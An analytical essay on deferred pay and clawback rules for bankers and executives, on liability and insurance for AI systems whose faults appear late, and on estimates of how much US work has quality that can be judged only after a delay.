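*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015) shows that regulating deferred pay can make bankers either more or less careful. In its model, an employee has two tasks: finding business and checking that it is sound. The bank sees new business at once, but learns how well the employee checked it only as loans default or survive.

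Suppose a bank pays an employee a large bonus on the day a loan is signed, and a regulator then forbids any bonus before year 4. Since the bank has to wait anyway, it may as well pay only if the loan is still sound. This gives the employee a reason to check borrowers, as the regulator intended.

Now suppose the bank already pays its bonuses at year 4, provided no defect has appeared, and the regulator requires it to wait until year 8. In the earlier example, this raises the expected cost of inducing care from 29 to 33, so a bank that gains 31 from careful work would stop paying for it. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that compulsory deferral is most likely to help where banks reward new business heavily, for instance because they compete fiercely for customers. It is most likely to backfire where the bank bears most of the risk itself, or uses separate staff to find business and to check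 it. Higher capital requirements also make it more likely to backfire, because they leave a bank with more of its own money at stake.

These results come from a model, and the direction of the effect in a real bank depends on figures that a regulator may not know. Some regulators have instead restricted payments at the point of sale. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the UK stopped financial advisers from accepting commission from product providers in 2013, and that Dutch authorities limited the initial commission on life insurance to half of the total.

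### What clawbacks reach in the United States

The main American clawback rule, Rule 10D-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), applies only when a listed company has to correct its accounts. The company must then recover any pay that executives received beyond what they would have earned under the corrected figures. The underlying law, quoted in Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* (2025), covers restatements caused by "material noncompliance" with financial reporting requirements.

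For example, a chief executive receives a \$3 million bonus because reported profits passed a target. The company later finds an error, and the corrected profits would have earned a bonus of \$1.8 million. The chief executive owes \$1.2 million, even if somebody else made the error. Crowe's *Accounting restatement* explains that the company must calculate this amount without deducting any tax the executive has paid on it. The rule covers the three completed financial years before the company had to prepare the restatement.

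The SEC's clawback rule applies to current and former executive officers. It counts share price and total shareholder return as financial measures, according to JD Supra's *What You Need to Know About the SEC's Final Clawback Rules*. It does not cover shares that an executive earns only by staying for a number of years, or bonuses that depend only on non-financial goals.

Rule 10D-1 doesn't cover bad decisions. If a chief executive buys a rival and the purchase ruins the company, the rule doesn't require the company to recover any pay as long as its accounts reported the losses correctly. A company can choose to write a broader clawback into its own contracts.

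A clawback with a narrow trigger can also lead companies to cause harm that the trigger doesn't cover. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) examined American companies that had adopted clawbacks voluntarily. It found that they did less to inflate their profits through accounting choices and more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending. Cutting research raises this year's profit without misstating anything, and the harm comes later and doesn't trigger the clawback. Companies that choose to adopt a clawback may differ from others, so the clawbacks may not have caused the whole change.

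### What UK bank rules require

British rules reach further, but only within banking. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, applies them to "material risk takers", the staff whose work can seriously affect a bank's risks. Under the PRA's guidance, malus cancels deferred pay before the employee receives it, and clawback recovers pay afterwards. Small banks are exempt from the clawback rules.

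| | US Rule 10D-1 | UK rules for banks |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Executive officers of listed companies | Material risk takers, with exemptions for lower bonuses |
| What triggers recovery | A correction to the accounts | Misbehaviour, material error or a material failure of risk management |
| How far back | Three completed financial years | At least seven years from the award |
| How much | The excess over what correct accounts would have paid | An appropriate amount, which the bank decides |

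For senior managers, a bank can extend the seven-year clawback period to at least ten years if an investigation is under way. It can also cancel deferred pay if its performance suffers a material downturn. The current rules in the PRA's *Remuneration* require the bank to pursue former employees too, though it may consider their seniority and how close they were to the failure.

The PRA shortened the minimum deferral period for bonuses in October 2025. Banks must now hold back at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. The previous minimum for the most senior managers was seven years, and payments could begin only in the third year. The PRA also dropped the requirement that employees keep deferred shares for a further six to 12 months after receiving them.

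The change is larger than the fall from seven years to four suggests, because the bank can release the money in instalments as the years pass. Take a senior manager with a £1 million bonus and equal yearly payments:

| Just before the end of | Still withheld under the old rules | Still withheld under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Year 3 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| Year 4 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
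| Year 7 | £120,000 | Nothing |

The regulators chose four years partly because of data on how long bad outcomes take to come to light. According to the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking in recent years came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. More than a fifth therefore appeared in the fourth year, when the bank in the example may be withholding only £117,000 of the original million. The deferral period matches these delays slightly better than that, because it starts when the bank awards the bonus, some months after the decisions being rewarded. But the analysis includes only discovered failures, so it may understate how long the slowest ones take to appear.

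The PRA relies on other rules to cover the gap. Banks should freeze payments to anyone under investigation, and they can cut deferred pay from later years to punish an earlier failure. Once no deferred pay is left, they have to use clawback. Withholding money is much easier than recovering it from a former employee who may have spent it or go to court, so a seven-year clawback does not fully replace a seven-year deferral.

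### How employers and staff get round the rules

An employee can escape deferral by changing jobs if the new bank replaces the bonus that the old one was withholding. The UK rules try to prevent this by requiring the new bank to keep the replacement open to reduction or recovery for at least as long as the original would have been. If the old bank later finds misbehaviour or a failure of risk management, it decides how much it would have taken back and notifies the new bank, which must then reduce the payment or try to recover it.

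A simpler way to avoid deferral is to pay a higher salary, which isn't deferred. When the European Union capped bankers' bonuses in 2014, banks raised fixed pay, sometimes through new "allowances" tied to a role. The cap, which the UK abolished in 2023, limited the size of bonuses rather than their timing, but a deferral rule gives banks a similar reason to shift pay into salary. That leaves bankers with less pay at risk when a loan goes bad, and makes the bank's costs harder to cut in a bad year.

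The current UK rules contain a threshold that could have the same effect. Staff who earn no more than £660,000 are exempt from deferral if bonuses make up at most 33% of their pay. A banker with a salary of £330,000 and an equal bonus has to wait for £132,000 of the bonus. If the same total were split into a salary of £450,000 and a bonus of £210,000, the banker could receive the whole bonus at once. The PRA defends the 33% limit by arguing that people whose bonuses make up more of their pay have more reason to take imprudent risks. It also expects shorter deferral to encourage banks to pay more in bonuses and less in salary, which would put more pay at risk. The new rules have not been in force long enough to test that forecast.

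### Who pays when an AI system's work fails

An AI model has no wages to withhold or savings to recover. Training can reward or penalise its behaviour, but if its developer learns in 2029 that code the model wrote in 2026 was hard to change, the developer will probably have retired the model by then. Warranties and liability can influence only the company that built the system or the one that uses it. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

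Some companies now charge for AI by result. In 2025 the software company Intercom charged 99 cents each time its customer service agent, Fin, resolved a query. It counted a query as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory or left without asking for more help. This improves on charging for every attempt, but payment still depends on the customer's immediate reaction. If a customer leaves happy with wrong advice about a refund, the query counts as resolved. Intercom could make the price depend on later results by charging, say, 50 cents at once and the rest after 90 days if the customer had not come back with the same problem.

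Catalini and colleagues argue that once anybody can automate a task cheaply, suppliers will compete on their willingness to take responsibility for the outcome, and will sell an "indemnified outcome" instead of software. A supplier would need enough capital to pay for failures and enough records of past errors to keep failures rare. They recommend charging for each use, plus a premium based on how hard the task is to verify. Under a flat subscription, a customer who uses an agent for tax returns pays the same as one who uses it for meeting notes, although the tax returns expose the supplier to much larger claims.

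The case for liability is that a company may otherwise bear little of the damage it causes. Suppose a check costs \$40 and prevents \$100 of expected harm. A company that bears 30% of the harm saves only \$30 by running the check, so it doesn't run it. Delay lowers that share further, because the company may have closed, or the customer may have lost track of the cause, before the harm appears. Strict liability and compulsory insurance would raise the share. A company that bore the full \$100 would run the check even if no regulator specified it.

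Insurers have begun to sell this kind of insurance. Catalini and colleagues report that the voice AI company ElevenLabs launched an insured agent in February 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company first certified the agent under a standard called AIUC-1, using tests that included simulated attacks, and insurers used the results to price the risk. A year earlier, insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun to offer cover, designed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, such as a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

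Both arrangements depend heavily on things an insurer can measure early. Simulated attacks show how an agent behaves before anyone relies on it, and a company can measure a chatbot's accuracy every week. Neither method would reveal that an agent's patches pass every test but become expensive to change in year three. If such losses eventually lead to claims, insurers will learn to price them, but until then they have little more evidence than the customer does.

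The length of the policy matters as much as its size. Professional liability insurance usually covers claims made during the policy year, whenever the work was done. If a supplier of agent-written code buys a one-year policy like this in 2026 and doesn't renew it, a customer who finds a fault in 2029 can seek compensation only from the supplier. French builders' insurance avoids this problem because it covers the building work itself for the full ten years.

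Insurers of AI also face the risk that many copies of a model can make the same mistake. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a \$50,000 claim. Expected claims come to \$5 million. If failures are independent, total claims will almost certainly stay below \$7 million, and the insurer can plan for that. If all the customers use one model that fails either for everyone or for no one, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing \$500 million. To reduce this risk, Catalini and colleagues suggest using different families of models to check each other's work.

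They also think that the companies running the agents may be better able to insure them than traditional insurers, because they can watch the agents' behaviour and intervene before a loss grows. Traditional insurers have the capital but rely on past claims, which go out of date quickly as models change. The point about information is fair, but a company that runs the agent, keeps its logs and decides the claims also has a reason to overlook failures. It gains from every fault that stays hidden until the cover expires, much as a banker gains when a bad loan doesn't fail until year eight. A customer would want an outside party to hold the logs.

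For code, a maintenance contract may work better than a warranty. The customer could buy a program and the next three years of changes to it, at prices agreed at delivery. If the code turns out to be hard to change, the supplier bears the extra cost, and nobody has to work out which patch was at fault. The two sides would need a way to price unforeseen changes, perhaps by size. Towards the end of the third year, the supplier would again have a reason to take shortcuts, because someone else may bear the cost of changes in the fourth.

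## How much of the economy's work has delayed quality

No study seems to have measured what share of the economy's work has delayed quality. Governments count jobs and wages, and researchers have rated thousands of tasks for how well they suit AI, but nobody appears to have recorded how long it takes to find out whether people did each task well. Any answer would also depend on what is counted and how long a delay must be to matter.

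### Tasks, jobs, wages or value added

An invented company has nine clerks, who earn \$40,000 each, and a chief executive, who earns \$240,000. The clerks all do the same four tasks, and a supervisor can judge how well each task was done within a week. The chief executive also has four tasks. Two of these, choosing new products and buying other companies, take up 60% of the executive's time, and their results take years to appear. The company makes a yearly profit of \$400,000, so its value added (here, wages plus profit) is \$1 million.

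| What to count | Share with delayed quality |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 25% (2 of 8) |
| Jobs made up mostly of delayed tasks | 10% (1 of 10) |
| Hours | 6% |
| Wages | 24% |
| Value added, if the two delayed tasks get credit for all the profit | 54% |

Counting tasks ignores how many people do each one. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 310 farm labour contractors and 4.3 million home health and personal care aides, but a task from either job counts once. Counting jobs means classing all of a chief executive's work as having delayed quality, when 40% of it does not. Weighting tasks by wages is a reasonable compromise, because wages reflect both the time people spend and roughly what employers think it is worth, and there are good official data on them. But wages don't reflect the stakes, since a bad merger can cost a company far more than the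 salary of the person who proposed it.

How much work counts as delayed depends as much on the cut-off for the delay as on the unit. According to the data behind the UK's bonus rules, most of bankers' risk-taking counts as delayed if the cut-off is one year, but not if it is five. The amount also depends on how accurate a judgment has to be. With a one-year cut-off, the 1,000 patches in the earlier example are delayed work for a manager who needs judgments that have a correlation of 0.9 with final quality, but not for one who needs 0.7.

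### What existing ratings show about feedback

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) may have come closest to collecting the data needed to estimate how much work has delayed quality. For *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, they took 2,069 work activities from O\*NET, a US database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. People on a crowdsourcing site rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed with 23 statements about each activity. One statement was that feedback on the task is immediate. But the paper combines the ratings into a single score for how well each activity suits machine learning, and does not report the distribution of answers to that statement.

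The combined score averaged 3.47. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.90, and massage therapists lowest, at 2.78. Scores varied nearly three times as much between tasks as between occupations, because most jobs mix tasks that suit machines with tasks that don't. Most jobs probably also mix quickly judged and slowly judged tasks, so it is usually wrong to classify a whole occupation as one or the other.

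Even a full set of answers about immediate feedback would measure delayed quality imperfectly. A lecturer immediately sees students' faces, and a financial adviser immediately hears a client's thanks, but these reactions are weak evidence of how good the work was. The raters were also members of the public, and someone who has never built a roof may know how soon the client pays for it but not how soon a badly built one starts to leak.

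In a later talk, *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, Brynjolfsson (2020) divided each occupation's wages among its tasks using weights from O\*NET, then added up the wages for each task across all occupations. Activities that were both highly measurable and highly suited to machine learning accounted for \$713 billion. That would be under 7% of American wages in May 2025, and was a somewhat larger share at the time, when total wages were lower. The other 93% is not necessarily hard to measure, because an activity had to score above 4 for measurability and also be in the top tenth for suitability, so most would have failed even if all of them were easy to measure. The same method, applied to ratings of delay, would directly give the share of wages paid for work whose quality is revealed late.

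### The RL Feasibility Index

The more recent *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses language models to rate how feasible it would be to train an AI system by reinforcement learning (RL) on each of 17,951 O\*NET tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash first classified each task by whether it requires a physical body. The 43.9% classified as requiring one received an RL Feasibility Index of zero. The model scored the other 10,045 tasks from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how easily a developer could simulate the setting and whether the task produces something a grader can inspect. For these tasks, the index is the average of the eight scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

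One of the eight features is feedback, scored from 1 (rare, delayed and covering only the work as a whole) to 10 (continuous, immediate and specific to each step). The average was 5.9. About a quarter of the digital tasks, roughly 2,500, scored 4 or below, which is 14% of all tasks with valid scores. If every physical task also had slow feedback, the share would be 58%, so the index leaves a very wide range even if its feedback scores are right.

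The scores may not measure delay, for several reasons. The feedback item mixes delay with detail, so a task could score low because its feedback is a single overall mark, even if the mark arrives within minutes. Code with a good set of tests could score high, even though the tests passed the patch that never stored its heartbeat. The instructions also tell the model to allow for AI judges and for methods likely to exist within five years. An AI judge that rates a business plan in seconds would then count as fast feedback, even though its rating might have little to do with whether the business succeeds.

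The feedback score is also closely correlated with the other scores. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink calculated the single factor that best summarises all eight scores, and their weights imply that the feedback score has a correlation of about 0.96 with it. This may be because feedback, verification and ease of simulation go together in digital work, or because the model based all eight scores on one overall assessment of each task. Either way, the feedback score adds little to the overall index, and it can't reliably distinguish tasks where evidence of quality arrives late from tasks with no agreed way to check quality.

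Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, scored the same tasks. The correlations between the three models' overall scores for individual tasks were 0.87 to 0.90. These correlations are high partly because so many tasks score zero. If two models agreed on which tasks are physical but gave unrelated scores to the rest, the correlation between their scores would still be about 0.8. The models' scores for digital tasks are probably related, but all three models could still be wrong about when roofs leak or strategies fail.

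The index scores physical tasks at zero, which is sensible for an index of software training but a serious omission here. Construction jobs average 7.6, the lowest of any major group, because most of their tasks are physical. Yet a bad foundation can take years to crack, which is why French law makes builders liable for ten years.

Executives average 34.2, the lowest of any seniority level, compared with 37.0 for entry-level staff and 42.9 for mid-level staff. This fits Jaques's finding that time-spans lengthen with rank, but executives' work may score low because its success is a matter of opinion or because nobody can simulate it. Entry-level jobs score low partly because many are physical. Mental health counsellors and marriage therapists score five to seven points above the median occupation, although it may take months to find out whether they have helped.

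Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with an earlier measure of how much time language models could save in each occupation. Occupations above the median on the earlier measure but below the median on their index include chief executives, musicians and medical scientists. The whole group made up 5.4% of 93.7 million positions taken from professional profiles in October 2022. Its average salary was \$122,970, compared with \$93,783 for all positions, so it received about 7% of the pay. The group is a loose proxy for work with delayed quality, because some occupations are in it only because they involve manual laboratory work.

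The estimate also depends on who counts as a chief executive. Chief executives made up 45.8% of the positions in this set, or about 2.3 million people, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only 204,350. Many people who run tiny companies presumably use the title in their profiles, and the official figures leave out owners of unincorporated businesses.

### A rough estimate from American wages

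Official wage data allow a different estimate, with assumptions that readers can see and change. In May 2025 the United States had 155,495,730 employees with an average annual wage of \$69,770, for a total of \$10.85 trillion a year. The estimate counts work as having delayed quality if nobody can reliably judge its quality within a year of delivery.

A narrow list includes only occupations made up mainly of research, strategy and long-term advice:

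| Occupation | Employees | Average wage | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and their technicians | 1,473,260 | \$94,600 | \$139 billion |
| Management analysts, such as consultants | 898,280 | \$113,790 | \$102 billion |
| Chief executives | 204,350 | \$269,630 | \$55 billion |
| Financial and investment analysts | 361,980 | \$116,800 | \$42 billion |
| Personal financial advisers | 266,800 | \$156,670 | \$42 billion |
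| Total | 3,204,670 | | \$381 billion |

These occupations account for 2.1% of jobs and 3.5% of wages. The list leaves out general and operations managers, who are officially classed as "top executives", because most of them probably spend more time on this month's staffing and sales than on long-term strategy. Adding these 3.5 million managers, who earn \$473 billion, would raise the share of wages to 7.9%.

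A wide list adds those managers and the occupations in health care, education, software, law, construction and the rest of finance. All the occupations on the wide list earn \$4.3 trillion, or 40% of all wages.

Neither 3.5% nor 40% is a good estimate. The narrow list leaves out every teacher, doctor and programmer. The wide list includes every blood sample a nurse takes and every broken link a programmer fixes, and people can judge that work the same day. The next step is to guess what fraction of each group's work is really delayed. The table gives a cautious guess and a generous one:

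| Group | Total wages | Delayed, cautious guess | Delayed, generous guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, strategy and long-term advice | \$381 billion | 40% | 80% |
| General and operations managers | \$473 billion | 10% | 40% |
| Doctors, nurses and other health practitioners | \$1,068 billion | 10% | 40% |
| Health care support | \$322 billion | 0% | 10% |
| Education and libraries | \$615 billion | 20% | 60% |
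| Software and mathematics | \$632 billion | 15% | 50% |
| Other financial specialists | \$224 billion | 10% | 30% |
| Law | \$182 billion | 20% | 50% |
| Construction and extraction | \$418 billion | 10% | 30% |
| Wages for delayed work | | \$625 billion | \$1,922 billion |
| Share of all US wages | | 6% | 18% |

The result is only illustrative because nobody has data on the fractions, though some are easier to defend than others. More than half of health care support workers are home health and personal care aides, who help people wash, dress and eat, and a client or relative can usually tell at once whether they do it well. Even scientists do a good deal of work that colleagues can check promptly, such as running equipment and analysing data. The 1.4 million teaching assistants outside universities spend much of their time supervising children, and a head teacher can see how well they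 do it.

The range depends most on health practitioners. Raising the fraction of their work counted as having delayed quality from 10% to 40% adds \$320 billion, or three percentage points of all wages. Most patients in the Nairobi clinics got better whatever the clinician did, which favours the lower figure if routine visits are typical. But doctors who treat cancer or heart disease may not learn for years whether they chose the right treatment. Doctors hold 8% of the jobs in this group but earn 20% of its wages, so their work counts for more in an estimate based on pay.

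The estimate also assumes that none of the work paid for by the other 60% of wages has delayed quality, which is surely wrong. For example, the wide list leaves out engineers and architects, but a bridge can take decades to show a fault. If 5% of the work in the remaining occupations has delayed quality, the range rises from 6–18% to 9–21%.

The official wage figures leave out self-employed people, most farms and all private households. They also exclude some bonuses, which are a large part of executives' and bankers' pay, and unpaid work such as bringing up children, whose results come very late.

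A cut-off of one month would raise the estimate, because managers often need a quarter or two to find out whether a new sales plan or a new employee is any good. A cut-off of five years would lower it, because many software faults and most bad loans are discovered sooner. The work still counted would be mainly long-term research, some medical treatment, retirement plans and buildings.

### Machines take the quickly measured tasks first

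The share of human work whose quality shows only later may rise as AI spreads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue in a footnote that the tasks easiest to measure tend to suit machine learning best, since a machine needs measured results to learn from. As machines take over these tasks, people keep the ones with noisier results, and employers find their work harder to evaluate.

When machines take over quickly judged tasks, delayed tasks become a larger share of people's work. Suppose a job takes 40 hours a week, with 30 hours of quickly judged tasks and 10 of delayed ones. If an AI system takes over 20 of the quick hours, the employer needs half as many people, and each spends 20 hours a week on delayed tasks instead of 10. The delayed share of people's work rises from 25% to 50%, although it is still 25% of all the work, including the machine's. If 12% of work in the whole economy is delayed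 (about the middle of the estimate from wages) and machines take over half of everything else, the delayed share of people's work rises to 21%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that workers may need extra pay to accept jobs like this. If an employee's bonus is based on one slow, noisy result instead of ten quick ones, it depends more on luck. The employer can pay a higher fixed salary instead, but then has less influence over how carefully the employee works.

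The argument assumes that machines take over only the tasks people can measure. That was more plausible in 2018 than it is now, because language models learn many skills from text before anyone rates their answers. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's results also suggest that the tasks models can already help with differ from the tasks developers can easily train them on. Across all tasks, the correlation between their index and the earlier measure of time saved is 0.91. Without physical tasks, it falls to 0.38, and with two other versions of the earlier measure it is close to zero. The two indices differ mostly on knowledge work and creative work, where a model can save time even though nobody can easily verify the result.

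Companies may therefore also give AI systems work whose quality shows only later, without knowing how well the systems do it. Catalini and colleagues describe the same danger in their Runaway Risk Zone. Such work might then hardly grow as a share of what people do, but AI systems would do more of it, with little evidence of its final quality.

### Better measurement moves work the other way

Some work can be judged immediately once people learn more about it. Each completed medical trial, such as CAST, lets people judge some treatment decisions when they are made instead of waiting for the results. But each new drug adds decisions that can't be judged this way until its own trials are complete.

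New sources of data can also reveal quality sooner. In his talk, Brynjolfsson lists real-time diagnostics of machinery and engines among them. A bad engine repair might once have gone unnoticed until the engine failed the next year, but if sensors record the engine's temperature and vibration, the owner may see the fault in the first week. A surrogate index can do the same for a training programme once researchers have followed enough earlier participants.

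Much of the data companies now collect will not help with delay. According to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, Meta has begun recording employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train AI agents, and OpenAI reportedly expects AI systems to train on recordings of professionals' daily work. These recordings show how an employee wrote a plan. To learn whether the plan was good, the company would also have to record what happened afterwards, perhaps for years, and match the result to the right employee and recording.

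### How the supply of data steers automation

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models firms that can use either people or machines for each task and choose whichever is cheaper. In the model, doing a task produces data that make machines better at it. Better machines then do more of the task, which produces more data. According to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, Farboodi and colleagues argue that a task generates the most useful data when people can verify its results and it gives frequent reward signals. Tasks with delayed quality give infrequent reward signals, and their results are often hard to verify.

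If data from one task are no use for any other, how far automation goes depends on $\sigma$, which measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, and $\eta$, which measures how strongly extra data raise a machine's productivity. If $\sigma \le 1/\eta$, machines eventually do almost everything. If $\sigma$ is higher, the economy may concentrate on the tasks that already have plenty of data, and people may keep doing the rest permanently.

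Even where automation is eventually complete, the last tasks take a very long time to automate. If the stock of machines does not grow, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For illustration, if that power were one half, people who did 40% of tasks in year 1 would do 20% in year 4, 10% in year 16 and 5% in year 64. Farboodi and colleagues stress that machines could do these remaining tasks, but people can still do them more cheaply.

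In this model, delay alone would hold a task back less as time passes. Suppose a quick task and a task with a five-year delay both produce data at a steady rate. After ten years the slow task has half as much usable data as the quick one, and after 50 years it has 90% as much. But Farboodi and colleagues assume that data never go out of date. If data lose half their value every two and a half years, results that arrive after five years are only a quarter as useful as immediate results. The slow task would then never have more than about a quarter as much useful data as the quick one. Knowledge about code and marketing plans may age about this fast, while knowledge of how concrete cracks probably ages much more slowly. Companies also make so few major strategic decisions that data on them would be scarce even if the results came in the same day.

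Data from one task can also help with another. When Farboodi and colleagues add such spillovers, they find that automation is eventually complete for any values of $\sigma$ and $\eta$, as long as some chain of related tasks connects every task to every other. However, automation can be very uneven for a long time. If a core of data-rich tasks shares data mostly within itself, machines take over the core quickly while people go on doing most of the work elsewhere. Delayed work could be inside or outside the core. Many programming tasks have quick tests, and skill at those tasks may carry over to writing code that is easy to change. It is less obvious which quick task would help a model learn to choose a merger.

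The delayed share of spending can change even if the amount of delayed work doesn't, because automation makes other tasks cheaper. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, spending on a task is proportional to $p^{1-\sigma}$, where $p$ is its price. Suppose delayed tasks account for 12% of spending, and automation cuts the price of everything else by 90%. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, tasks are poor substitutes for each other, and the delayed share rises to 30%. If $\sigma$ is 2, they are good substitutes, so buyers switch to the cheaper tasks and the delayed share falls to about 1%. The first case seems more realistic for much delayed work, since a patient who needs a diagnosis can't replace it with cheap letters, but people also give up expensive personal services when cheap alternatives are good enough.

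Farboodi and colleagues find that the market generally does not collect the right mix of data. A firm that uses machines for a task benefits from today's output but ignores much of the benefit of its data to others. When tasks are poor substitutes, a planner would put machines to work sooner on the tasks with the least data, because those tasks hold back everything else. A similar argument applies to following up old work. A company that tracks the results of its decisions for five years bears the whole cost, while much of the value may go to anyone who later trains a model on those results.
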